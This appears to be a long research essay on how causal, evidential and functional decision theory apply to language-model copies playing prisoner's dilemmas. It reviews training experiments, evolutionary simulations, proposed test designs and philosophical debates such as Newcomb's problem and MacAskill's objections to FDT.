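Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried two of the set-ups in the table with language models. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, in which a model always faces its own latest version. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions labelled A and B. When each player received credit for its own reward, every family ended up playing greedily. In the dilemma, all the models' average rewards began above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it.

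In another of the games, Trust-and-Split, players divide coins. Each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. Both do best over many rounds if they report their hands truthfully and let the player who values the coins more take them all. Models trained on their own rewards reported their hands truthfully but then asked for all the coins anyway.

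In this game, greedy models paired with each other earned an average of 27.5 each per round. When Piche and colleagues trained models by crediting each player with the sum of both players' rewards, pairs of the resulting models earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum. But these cooperative models also yielded to greedy ones, earning 17.5 to the greedy models' 50.6. Training had taught them to produce a high total but not to check whom they were playing.

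A third method, Advantage Alignment, considers how an agent's actions affect its opponent's rewards and how the agent has fared in recent rounds. Models trained this way mostly cooperated with one another and earned 41.6 each. Against greedy models, they earned 26.2 and limited their opponents to 30.0. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy play. All these games last several rounds, so the models could learn to return favours and punish greed. The experiments confirm that the credit rule matters for language models, but they do not test one-shot games.

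### Learning to use a difference score

An earlier experiment, by Oesterheld and colleagues in 2023, did use a one-shot game. They gave small neural networks a noisy score of how much the two players' policies differed. They first worked out why cooperation could be stable in a simpler version, where each player submits only a threshold and cooperates if the score is no higher than that threshold. In this version, the score is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, so if both players submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate.

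Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, and that one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The resulting gap of 0.1 between the thresholds raises both scores. The player who made the change gains 0.2 because it now cooperates only 80% of the time, but loses 0.3 because the other now cooperates only 90% of the time, so lowering the threshold leaves it 0.1 worse off. The reason is causal, as it is for programs that read each other's code, because the change alters the score that the other policy receives.

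The main experiment used a version of the dilemma that was harder to learn. Each action was a mathematical function, and a player cooperated more the closer its function was to a cooperative target. Each player's payoff was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Two networks took turns adjusting to each other's current policy. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.257. A network benefits from cooperating with similar policies only if its opponent already does the same, and a randomly initialised opponent almost never does.

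Oesterheld and colleagues added an earlier stage that trained each network to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated policies. When a network plays its exact copy, both players' policies change together, so this part of the training has the slope of +1. The networks learned to cooperate when the score was low and to move towards defection as it rose. They cooperated almost fully before they trained against each other, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Of the 28 runs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

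Some later researchers used language models instead of these small networks, as Kundu and colleagues did with their similarity scores. Others removed the score and let agents learn about each other through play.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, each on its own reward. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies that reacted only to the previous round. The agents had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent they faced. Across ten runs, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

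The agents needed a variety of opponents to learn to cooperate. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that received a label identifying the opponent at the start of each game. If the agents had been cooperating because they recognised a similar opponent, telling them that they faced another learner should have helped.

Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages and traced the cooperation to a different cause. An agent that had met only fixed strategies learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, getting it to cooperate more while keeping a larger share of the reward for itself. When two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened this behavior. Each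 agent's moves affected what the other did later in the game, so this explanation doesn't depend on reasoning about twins and would not apply to a single round.

### Selection among fixed types

Evolution can change a population's behaviour without any individual learning. In a simple model, each individual always cooperates or always defects, and types with higher average payoffs leave more offspring. Suppose that each individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are:

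- Cooperators: 2r + 2(1 − r)x
- Defectors: 1 + 2(1 − r)x

Cooperation spreads if r is above one half, whatever the value of x. With purely random meetings, r is 0 and defection spreads.

This threshold is the same as EDT's because a type's average payoff is taken over the opponents it meets, just as EDT averages over what the other player does given one's own act. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argues that Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT is the correct framework for evolution when meetings are correlated. But the individuals in such a model need not deliberate or follow EDT. For example, a bacterium that benefits its neighbours may spread because those neighbours are its clones.

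Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated agents that calculate what to do. The population of 10,000 started with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, defectors (standing for CDT agents) and FDT agents. Players each got 7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and its opponent 1, which are the standard payoffs multiplied by 3, plus 1. Before each game, both players received a signal that identified the other's type with 90% accuracy. In each generation, agents played 100 games, and then 1% of the population reproduced and 1% died, with odds that depended on their payoffs. Another 0.1% changed type at random.

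The CDT agents ignored the signal. An FDT agent gained by cooperating if there was more than a 50% chance that its opponent was also an FDT agent and had received the matching signal. When the signal indicated an FDT opponent, that chance was 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% in the first generation. FDT agents therefore cooperated with apparent FDT agents and defected against the others. They averaged 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and came to dominate the population over 750 generations.

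When the signal was at most 60% accurate, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win at about 65% accuracy. When CDT agents started with a large majority, FDT agents took over only with the help of mutation. Without it, the ratio stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent.

Topper also acknowledges that the FDT agents reason oddly. Even in a population of only FDT agents, they would defect whenever the signal indicated another type, although they could be certain that the signal was wrong. The simulation did not include EDT, so it gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. A much simpler agent, with a fixed rule of cooperating whenever the signal indicated its own type, would have spread in the same way.

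The matching rules also protect the FDT agents from defectors that imitate their signals, because in the simulation an agent that always defects usually sends a defector's signal. Suppose a mutant always defected but sent the same signals as an FDT agent. In a population of FDT agents, who earn 6.7 each, its opponents would cooperate 90% of the time and it would earn 9.4. Such mutants would multiply until the signal no longer justified cooperating. Selection can therefore show that a disposition spreads when a reliable signal accompanies it, but a different rule for signals could reverse the result.

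Topper hopes such simulations will help dissolve disputes about what it means to be rational, and would rather settle them "empirically than by philosophical argument". A causal theorist can accept every number in the simulation and still deny that it settles the dispute. Selection compares types of agent over many games, and an agent's type determines its signal. But an agent choosing in a particular game has already sent its signal, and defecting would earn it 3 more than cooperating whatever its opponent does.

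## Games that would separate evidential from functional decision theory

EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with an exact copy that chooses at the same time, so the plain twin game cannot show which theory a model follows. The theories disagree when a player has already seen the other's move, and when the players' choices match for a reason unrelated to how they think. An experimenter can describe both situations to a language model, but also needs control games, because a model can also cooperate out of altruism or because it favours its own kind.

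### Predictions for six opponents

The table shows what five kinds of player would do against six opponents, with the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1. The players in the first three columns want only their own points. The altruist follows CDT but values everyone else's points more than half as much as its own, which makes cooperation dominant. The last player also follows CDT but values others' points this much only when they go to instances of its own model.

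| Opponent | CDT | EDT | FDT | Altruist | Favours own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy choosing at the same time | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Copy that predicted the player's reply and has visibly cooperated | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Stranger whose choices match without shared reasoning | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
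| Fixed script | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Stranger known to do the opposite | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Stranger with a high similarity score from coin tosses | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

The CDT player always defects because its choice never affects the opponent's. The EDT player cooperates with an exact copy only if it doesn't already know its own policy or the copies share their random draws.

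A fixed script's move doesn't depend on the player's, so defecting is worth 1 point more under all three theories. The same is true with the coin-toss score, provided nothing else in the prompt suggests the players are alike. The altruist cooperates with a script only if someone the altruist cares about gets the script's points.

Against an opponent that makes the opposite choice, an EDT player expects 0 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. FDT also recommends defecting, whether or not the opponent's choice depends on the player's procedure. The altruist's choice here depends on its following CDT. An altruist that followed EDT would choose between 3 points for the stranger and 3 for itself, so it would defect unless it valued the stranger's points at least as much as its own.

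### When the copy's cooperation is visible

Suppose a copy moves first. It predicts how the responder would reply to cooperation, cooperates if it expects cooperation in return, and otherwise defects. The responder then sees that the copy cooperated.

An EDT player takes this observation into account before comparing its options. Its reply is then no longer evidence about the first move, so the player expects 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and defects.

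An FDT player asks what would follow from each answer its procedure could give to the input "the other player has cooperated". The copy's prediction depends on that answer. Suppose that the prediction is right 90% of the time, whichever answer the procedure gives, and that the responder always defects if it sees a defection:

- The procedure outputs "cooperate": 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9
- The procedure outputs "defect": 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

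FDT therefore recommends cooperating, even though the responder can see that defecting would earn it 3. If the prediction is right with probability a, the expected payoff is 1 + a for cooperating and 3 − 2a for defecting, so FDT recommends cooperation when a is above two thirds. If the copy cooperated without considering the reply, its move doesn't depend on the responder's procedure, and an FDT player defects.

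Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects the player, on seeing the million, to leave the $1,000 in the other. CDT and EDT players take both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an FDT player calculates an expected payoff of $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it, so it leaves the $1,000.

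Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone dying in the desert only if she expects them to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, although the two problems are equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the moral overtones of the rescue may explain the difference. A model might also respond differently to a rescue story than to a table of payoffs, so an experimenter should try both.

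MacDermott and colleagues trace FDT's answer in the transparent version to its "updatelessness", meaning that it evaluates a policy without first conditioning on what the player has observed. They point out that an updateless version of CDT would also leave the thousand. An updateless version of EDT would do the same, and would cooperate after a visible first move. Cooperation in that game is therefore evidence against ordinary EDT but doesn't show that the player cares about shared computation, which the game with a matching stranger tests.

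### When a stranger's choices match

Suppose a stranger's choice matches the player's 90% of the time, whichever action the player takes, but the stranger does not reason as the player does. An EDT player expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. An FDT player asks whether the stranger's choice would differ if its own procedure gave a different output. If it would not, the stranger's probability of cooperating is the same whatever the player does, and the player does better by defecting.

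FDT recommends cooperation only if the two players share some computation, but they don't need to share weights or a history. In Altair's version of the two-calculator example, Mayan engineers and Chinese mapmakers who have never had contact with each other build machines that multiply the same two numbers. Two models from different companies might share a computation in the same way.

Nobody has a reliable way to establish such dependence by experiment, so an experimenter needs a stranger whose choice clearly comes from something other than the player's reasoning.

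The usual example of a match without shared reasoning is the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An EDT player refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while CDT and FDT players smoke. According to the tickle defence, an EDT player may smoke too, because once it notices its urge to smoke, it may learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking. The same reasoning could make an EDT player defect against a matching stranger, if the match comes from an inclination that the player can detect in itself.

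Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion problem "badly confused" and prefer XOR blackmail, where self-knowledge does not change EDT's recommendation. An honest blackmailer who can predict the recipient sends a letter only if the recipient's house has no termites and the recipient will pay, or the house has termites and the recipient will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so an EDT player pays, although the payment has no effect on the termites.

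An experimenter could adapt this to the dilemma. A referee who knows the stranger's move predicts which move the player would make after receiving a message, and sends the message only if the two moves match. If the player receives it, cooperating means that the stranger cooperated too, which pays 2, and defecting means that the stranger defected too, which pays 1. An EDT player therefore cooperates, however well it knows itself.

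An FDT player sees that its reply affects only whether the message arrives. Suppose that the stranger cooperates half the time and that the player defects when it gets no message:

- If the procedure answers the message with "cooperate", the player gets 2 when the stranger cooperates and 1 when it defects, for an average of 1.5.
- If the procedure answers with "defect", the player gets 3 when the stranger cooperates and 1 when it defects, for an average of 2.

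FDT therefore recommends defecting. For the test to work, the referee must predict the model's actual answer, including the effect of any random draws. This is easiest at temperature zero.

### Telling FDT from favouritism

In the table above, the FDT player and the player who favours its own model make the same six choices. Two more opponents would distinguish them:

| Opponent | CDT | EDT | FDT | Altruist | Favours own model |
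|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that has visibly cooperated because it had orders to | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Stranger that predicted the player's reply and has visibly cooperated | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

The copy with orders also helps to test for reciprocity. A model may cooperate in return because people usually return favours, whether or not the other player predicted its reply. A model that follows FDT should cooperate only if the other player predicted its reply.

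### What existing experiments show

The game with an exact copy has the most evidence. Most of Kundu and colleagues' models cooperated at a stated similarity of 100%, as EDT and FDT recommend. These models defected when the prompt did not mention similarity, which is close to what a fixed script would produce and counts against general altruism under those instructions, although the opponent was another agent.

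Some models also cooperated in response to coin-toss scores, which no selfish player in the table would do, but the prompt included a claim that the agents reasoned alike, so this was not a clean test. Kundu and colleagues never told a model that its opponent would do the opposite, though some models assumed it. They used only simultaneous games, so their results don't show how these models would reply to a visible move, and they call for tests of sequential games.

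Za and colleagues found that models cooperate as much with a "correlated stranger" as with a correlated copy. This is evidence against favouritism, but it does not separate EDT from FDT or settle the case of the matching stranger. According to Kundu and colleagues, Za and colleagues told the models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and cooperation depended on whether the models expected shared reasoning. A stranger who reasons the same way resembles the second calculating machine in Altair's example. An EDT player treats its own choice as evidence of the stranger's, and an FDT player treats both choices as results of a shared computation, so both players cooperate.

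Meulemans and colleagues' agents reason in a way close to EDT, so they should cooperate with a stranger whose behaviour matches theirs if they infer enough similarity from that behaviour. To test this, an experimenter would need a partner whose behaviour matched theirs for some reason other than shared reasoning.

Kundu and colleagues' analysis of reasoning traces can't separate the theories either. It has categories for correlated decisions, causally linked decisions and superrationality, but none for the idea that both players' choices are outputs of one procedure.

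### An experiment to fill the gaps

An experimenter could run real copies of a model with public weights, control their random draws and describe the set-up truthfully. The visible first move creates a problem, because a model that always defects in reply would almost never see an accurate predictor cooperate. The experimenter could solve this by reversing 20% of otherwise accurate predictions at random and telling the players so. A fifth of the responders that would defect would then see real cooperation. FDT would still recommend cooperating, with an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.4 for defecting.

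The first mover should not predict the responder's choice by running the responder's exact prompt in advance. A responder might then suspect that it was the trial run, in which case its answer would causally affect the first move in the real game. If it also cared about the real responder's payoff, even CDT could recommend cooperating.

Models may also recognise the puzzle and repeat an answer they have read. The training prompts in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game. Kundu and colleagues warn that tests with false similarity scores may become less valid once models are familiar with them, so experimenters should keep new prompts private until they finish testing. They could also test a model trained without texts on decision theory, but it would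 have to be capable enough to follow the set-up.

Varying the probabilities would help to detect memorised answers, because a model that repeats one has no reason to switch from defecting to cooperating at the thresholds that FDT and EDT imply. After a visible first move, a model that follows FDT should start to cooperate once the prediction is more than two thirds likely to be right, while a model that follows EDT should always defect. With the matching stranger, the EDT model should start to cooperate once the match rate exceeds 75%, while the FDT model should always defect.

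The experimenter should also check that the model understands the game. In one trace, Kimi argued that its copy would give the same answer because the model was deterministic, although its answers varied from run to run. To keep the comprehension questions from influencing the choices, the experimenter could give the same prompt to separate instances and ask them about the payoffs, the source of the match and what the first mover knew.

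Ten runs per game are too few. If a model never cooperated in a hundred runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its true cooperation rate would extend only to about 4%. The runs should also use many different wordings, since changing "similar" to "different" was enough to alter some models' play.

### Whether models follow any theory

One objection is that models may follow no decision theory at all. The same model can argue from dominance in one run and from similarity in the next, and its choices can change with the wording of the prompt. If so, the question of whether it follows EDT or FDT may have no answer.

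But an experimenter can measure how well each theory predicts a model's choices without assuming that the model follows any of them. Against the eight opponents, each of the five kinds of player makes a different set of choices. A player that tossed a coin for each choice would match one of these sets completely in 5 of 256 cases, or about 2%. The theories should also predict choices under new wordings better than a simple habit does. For example, a model that cooperates whenever the prompt mentions similarity would look like an EDT follower until it faced the coin-toss score.

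A model that switches between arguments can still show a recognisable pattern. Suppose it uses a dominance argument in 40% of runs and a similarity argument in the other 60%. It should then cooperate with an exact copy about 60% of the time, whether its similarity argument is evidential or follows FDT. If the argument is evidential, it should cooperate about as often with a matching stranger, but almost never after a visible first move. If the argument follows FDT, it should cooperate about as often after a visible first move that depended on a prediction, but almost never with the stranger.

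Existing evidence suggests that models are partly consistent. Za and colleagues could forecast about half of the variation in a model's behaviour from a few earlier scenarios, though a model can be predictable from habit alone. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* gives more direct evidence. After training that favoured defection against copies, 24 of Kimi's answers to DTBench's 130 attitude questions moved from EDT's recommendation to CDT's, and only 2 moved the other way. Seven of the 24 were about predictors and only three about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the training affected more than Kimi's response to one game.

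In the same experiment, Kimi's answers after training were also inconsistent. It said in 18 of 20 answers that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, which it had never said before training. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it said no all 20 times. Its reasoning suggested that it had persuaded itself to agree with most of the forum's users that cooperation is rational.

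## Whether higher payoffs show that cooperation is rational

A causal theorist could think a model chooses badly even if it makes the choices that FDT recommends. People who think it is rational to cooperate with a copy therefore need an argument for that view, and the most direct one is that copies get 2 points each when they cooperate and 1 each when they defect. CDT and its rivals all measure success in points, so a player who follows CDT against a copy does worse by CDT's own measure than a player who cooperates with one.

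### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The argument from higher payoffs comes from Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box usually end up far richer than people who take both. One-boxers taunted two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart. Lewis answered for the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981).

The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price later set out the argument in steps, which Weatherson (2024) quotes in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* Applied to exact copies, the steps are:

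1. On average, copies that cooperate earn more than copies that defect.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So cooperating foreseeably does better than defecting.
4. So CDT recommends the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to choose what CDT rules out.

Causal theorists accept that cooperating copies earn more but deny that this shows the defectors made a mistake. A copy gets 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting if its opponent cooperates, and 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting if its opponent defects. Defecting therefore gets it 1 more in either case. Cooperating copies end up with more because their opponents' cooperation gives them better options, even though they choose the worse of the two.

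Lewis made the same reply about Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, he wrote, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He followed Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had argued in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will do well. James Joyce defended two-boxing similarly in 1999. On this view the predictor rewards a disposition to take one box, and the act itself earns nothing because the money is already in place. In the twin game nobody hands out rewards, but a player disposed to cooperate still benefits from having an opponent with the same disposition. The opponent's disposition is worth 2 points to the player, while the player loses 1 point by cooperating.

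Lewis didn't think this reply would move his opponents. He concluded that one-boxers need not even agree that a predictor could make irrationality pay. Suppose a predictor promises a million dollars to anyone who makes whichever choice is irrational under EDT. If that choice were taking one box, one-boxers could expect the million, and this expectation would make taking one box rational under EDT. The same reasoning applies to taking both boxes. If the two choices were equally good, nobody would get the million, and taking both would then be better by a thousand dollars. The predictor therefore can't keep the promise. Lewis called the result a "standoff", in which a follower of EDT can consistently treat foreseeable riches as a sign of rationality and a follower of CDT can consistently refuse to.

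Yudkowsky and Soares tried to settle whether higher payoffs show that a choice is rational by defining a fair problem, in which the outcome depends only on how an agent behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions. A predictor who rewarded people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet would be unfair, because it would reward a particular decision rule. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, since the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons.

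The twin game is harder to classify as fair because each player faces its own copy, so a CDT player and an FDT player have different opponents in nominally the same game. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a related difficulty in a footnote. They consider a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent unfair to FDT agents, but they don't know of a principled way to convert it into an equivalent game for other kinds of agents.

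### Which players to compare

Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. They come to agree about every expected payoff and disagree only about which payoffs to compare. In the twin game, Erica would compare the 2 that a cooperator can expect with the 1 that a defector can expect. Chloe would insist on giving both acts the same opportunities, which here means comparing them against the same opponent. She would compare a defector's 1 with the 0 that cooperating would have earned against that defector's opponent, and a cooperator's 2 with the 3 that defecting would have earned against that cooperator's opponent.

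Running the game cannot decide between the two sides, because both predict the same payoffs. Each side might even find evidence in the records. Suppose one model cooperates with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and that copies of each draw their actions separately. Chloe would point out that in the first model's games, defections earn 2.8 on average and cooperations earn 1.8. A supporter of FDT would point out that the first model averages 1.9 overall and the second only 1.1.

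Ahmed accepts that taking both boxes is best given what the boxes already contain, but says this "looks beside the point", because people who attend to it consistently do worse. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, replies that practical rationality is about making the best of one's actual situation, and that results matter only if the players face the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which he lets CDT's supporters order from a five-star menu and gives EDT's supporters a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. CDT's supporters eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT.

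The argument then depends on what counts as the same choice. For Schwarz, two players have the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, so a copy facing a cooperator and a copy facing a defector have different choices. Ahmed goes by the player's information, so two copies with the same prompt have the same choice. Supporters of FDT even treat players who see different things in the boxes of a transparent Newcomb's problem as facing the same problem. Each method favours the theory of the people who use it. For example, applying Schwarz's test requires first deciding whether the other copy's move is outside the player's control, which is what the two sides disagree about. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral justification for his method, and concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question.

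The argument from higher payoffs can also count against EDT. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, a player bets on a baseball game that the Yankees win 90% of the time and the Red Sox 10%. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before betting, the player learns from a perfect predictor whether the bet will win. EDT then recommends the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. A player who follows this advice loses an average of 70 cents a game, while one who follows CDT bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

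*Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price 2011) objects that Arntzenius's example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong set of acts. Weatherson offers another example, in which a player sees a coin toss and sends a signal, and a demon who has predicted the player's strategy guesses how the coin landed. A follower of EDT averages 42 and a follower of one version of CDT averages 127. If one of the payoffs were below 60 instead of 400, the EDT player would do better, although neither theory uses that payoff in the only decision on which they disagree.

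Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently use the argument from riches. The argument favors the theory that would have been best to adopt at the start, whereas EDT evaluates each choice when the player makes it. He leaves open whether supporters of theories like FDT can use the argument, since they already judge choices by which policy would have been best to have. If he is right, the higher payoffs of cooperating copies may support FDT more than EDT.

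### Whether a copy could defect alone

Another objection to CDT, from Carlsmith, is that exact copies can't make different choices, so neither could ever get 3. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT player facing a perfect predictor imagines the predictor making a mistake just this once. Similarly, a CDT player facing an exact copy imagines the copy failing to match it this one time. Leslie (1991) had already argued that a person's act can settle what their true double does without causing it. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as causing for ensuring that things get done.

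transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *One David Lewis defects on another*, describes two identical robots loyal to opposing gangs, so that neither has any wish to help the other. The essay's author would tell a robot that defected: "If you had cooperated, then the other one would have cooperated as well." A robot that agreed with Lewis would answer that the other defected and would have done so regardless. Neither is wrong about what happened, and they would make the same prediction about the next game. They disagree about a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

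When causal theorists say that a player would do better by defecting, they are holding the copy's actual move fixed and comparing the payoffs of each act, not predicting what a defector will get. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether English speakers use "if" this way, but allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the meaning they need. That leaves open why a player should be guided by an "if" with this meaning.

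They can also point out that impossible cases are hard to avoid. A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input, so anyone who compares its options has to imagine something that can't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and say that the theories differ in practice, since FDT agents get richer. But this reply relies on the argument from riches, which is already in dispute.

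The impossibility of a lone defection is also a fragile reason to cooperate, because it no longer holds if the copies match only 99% of the time. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is infallible, and attributes that belief to a well-known cognitive illusion. Copies of a language model at a temperature above zero do sometimes defect alone. If they match 99% of the time whichever act the player takes, the player can expect 1.98 from cooperating and 1.02 from defecting, so the argument from average payoffs remains almost as strong.

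Yudkowsky and Soares describe a different case in which a CDT player seems to act against its own beliefs. In their story, Death can perfectly predict where a man will be. In a version with copies, an instance would hide in one of two rooms, and a seeker would look in whichever room an exact copy, given the same prompt, had picked. Escaping is worth 10 points, and the instance can give up 1 point to let a truly random coin choose the room. The seeker always finds the instance if it doesn't use the coin, leaving it with 0 points, but with the coin it escapes half the time and averages 4.

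When a CDT player chooses between the rooms and the coin, it treats its probabilities for where the seeker will look as fixed. Whatever those probabilities are, at least one room appears to offer a 50% or better chance of escape, worth at least 5 points. The player therefore declines the coin and gets 0, even though it knows that the seeker will look in whichever room it chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that more refined versions of CDT also decline the coin. A causal theorist could reply that a player offered the coin earlier, before choosing a room, should buy it, because the player could foresee that its own later choice would fail. On this view, the best choice depends on when the player makes it, as it does in the twin game.

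### Objections to FDT

Some objections to FDT don't depend on defending CDT. The philosopher William MacAskill's best-known objection, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, uses a case called Bomb. A player must take one of two boxes. The left box is free, but the player can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn them to death if they take it. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the player would take the right one. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

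FDT recommends the left box. If the player's procedure output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and not put the bomb there, and the player would save $100. MacAskill thinks this violates the basic requirement that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most. The twin game has a milder version of the problem. A player who can see that its copy has cooperated is certain to get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, and FDT recommends cooperating if the copy predicted the reply reliably enough.

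Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the essay, replied that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the player saw anything. Always taking the left box leads to death once in 10²⁴ cases, while always taking the right box costs $100 every time. Few people would pay $100 to avoid such a small risk. MacAskill answers that the player in the story no longer faces a small risk. Another reader noted that the story doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of the player saw. If the simulated player saw no bomb and took the left box, a real player who sees the bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. Taking the right box is then compatible with a theory like FDT.

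Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar complaint about blackmail. He says that someone who can escape ruin by paying $1 should pay, and that it doesn't matter that people who never pay seldom receive threats. He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. In another example, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have existed, so FDT advises him to have them. He follows this advice and is miserable. FDT agents do worse than CDT agents here because FDT considers how its advice would have affected everyone who followed it.

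Another of MacAskill's objections is directly relevant to copies. FDT requires a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm, and he doubts that there is one. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator doesn't. The two machines compute the same thing in different notation if the sign means "positive" in that country, but they compute different things if it means "negative".

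The objection is weakest for exact copies, because they run the same algorithm under any interpretation that treats identical files and prompts alike. It is stronger when the prompts differ. Suppose one copy's prompt labels cooperation A0 and defection A1, the other's reverses the labels, and the model tends to pick A0. If both copies pick A0, one will cooperate and the other will defect. Whether they ran the same procedure depends on whether the output is the label or the action it stands for.

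MacAskill also objects that FDT makes too much depend on small differences. If a physical process both inclines people to take one box and puts the money in it, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If someone observes that process and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends taking one. The recommendation would have to switch somewhere in a gradual series of cases between these two. A supporter of FDT could answer that it switches when the prediction starts to depend on the player's reasoning, which is what FDT was designed to detect. But successive versions of a language model also form a gradual series, and nobody has shown where in it the dependence ends. Kundu and colleagues avoid a sudden break in their equilibrium model by using a degree of similarity between 0 and 1, which they propose measuring from how models answer and reason on benchmarks.

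Demski replied that the difficulty of saying what a computation is affects other theories too once the agents are computer programs, and that FDT at least makes it explicit. That is fair, but the difficulty still prevents Yudkowsky and Soares from using FDT to give definite advice about many near copies.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

According to MacAskill, the claim that FDT agents "get the most utility" combines two questions: which act is right, and which way of deciding is best to have. A person can favor FDT on one question and not on the other. For copies of a model, the person who chooses the way of deciding may also differ from the one who chooses the act.

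Suppose that a developer sets the probability p with which a model cooperates, and then runs two copies that draw their actions separately. Each copy's average payoff is again 1 + p, which rises from 1 at p = 0 to 2 at p = 1. The developer's edit causes both copies to change, so a developer who follows CDT chooses p = 1. CDT gives different advice to people who control less:

| Who chooses | What the choice affects | Average payoff to the copy | CDT's advice |
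|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who sets the weights for both copies | Both acts | 1 + p | Cooperate (p = 1) |
| User who writes one copy's prompt | One act | 1 − p + 2q, with the other copy's q fixed | Defect (p = 0) |
| The copy, during the game | One act | 1 − p + 2q, with the other copy's q fixed | Defect (p = 0) |

The developer's choice is therefore not evidence against CDT. Schwarz makes the same point about Newcomb's problem. Everyone agrees that a person who could choose before the prediction whether to be a one-boxer should become one, but the problem doesn't offer that choice.

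MacAskill proposes a "global" version of CDT, which evaluates agents and rules as well as acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can imply that defecting is the right act but that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell who is a cooperator. With copies, a cooperator is the right sort of agent to be even in a single game that nobody observes, provided that whoever chooses the disposition chooses it for both copies.

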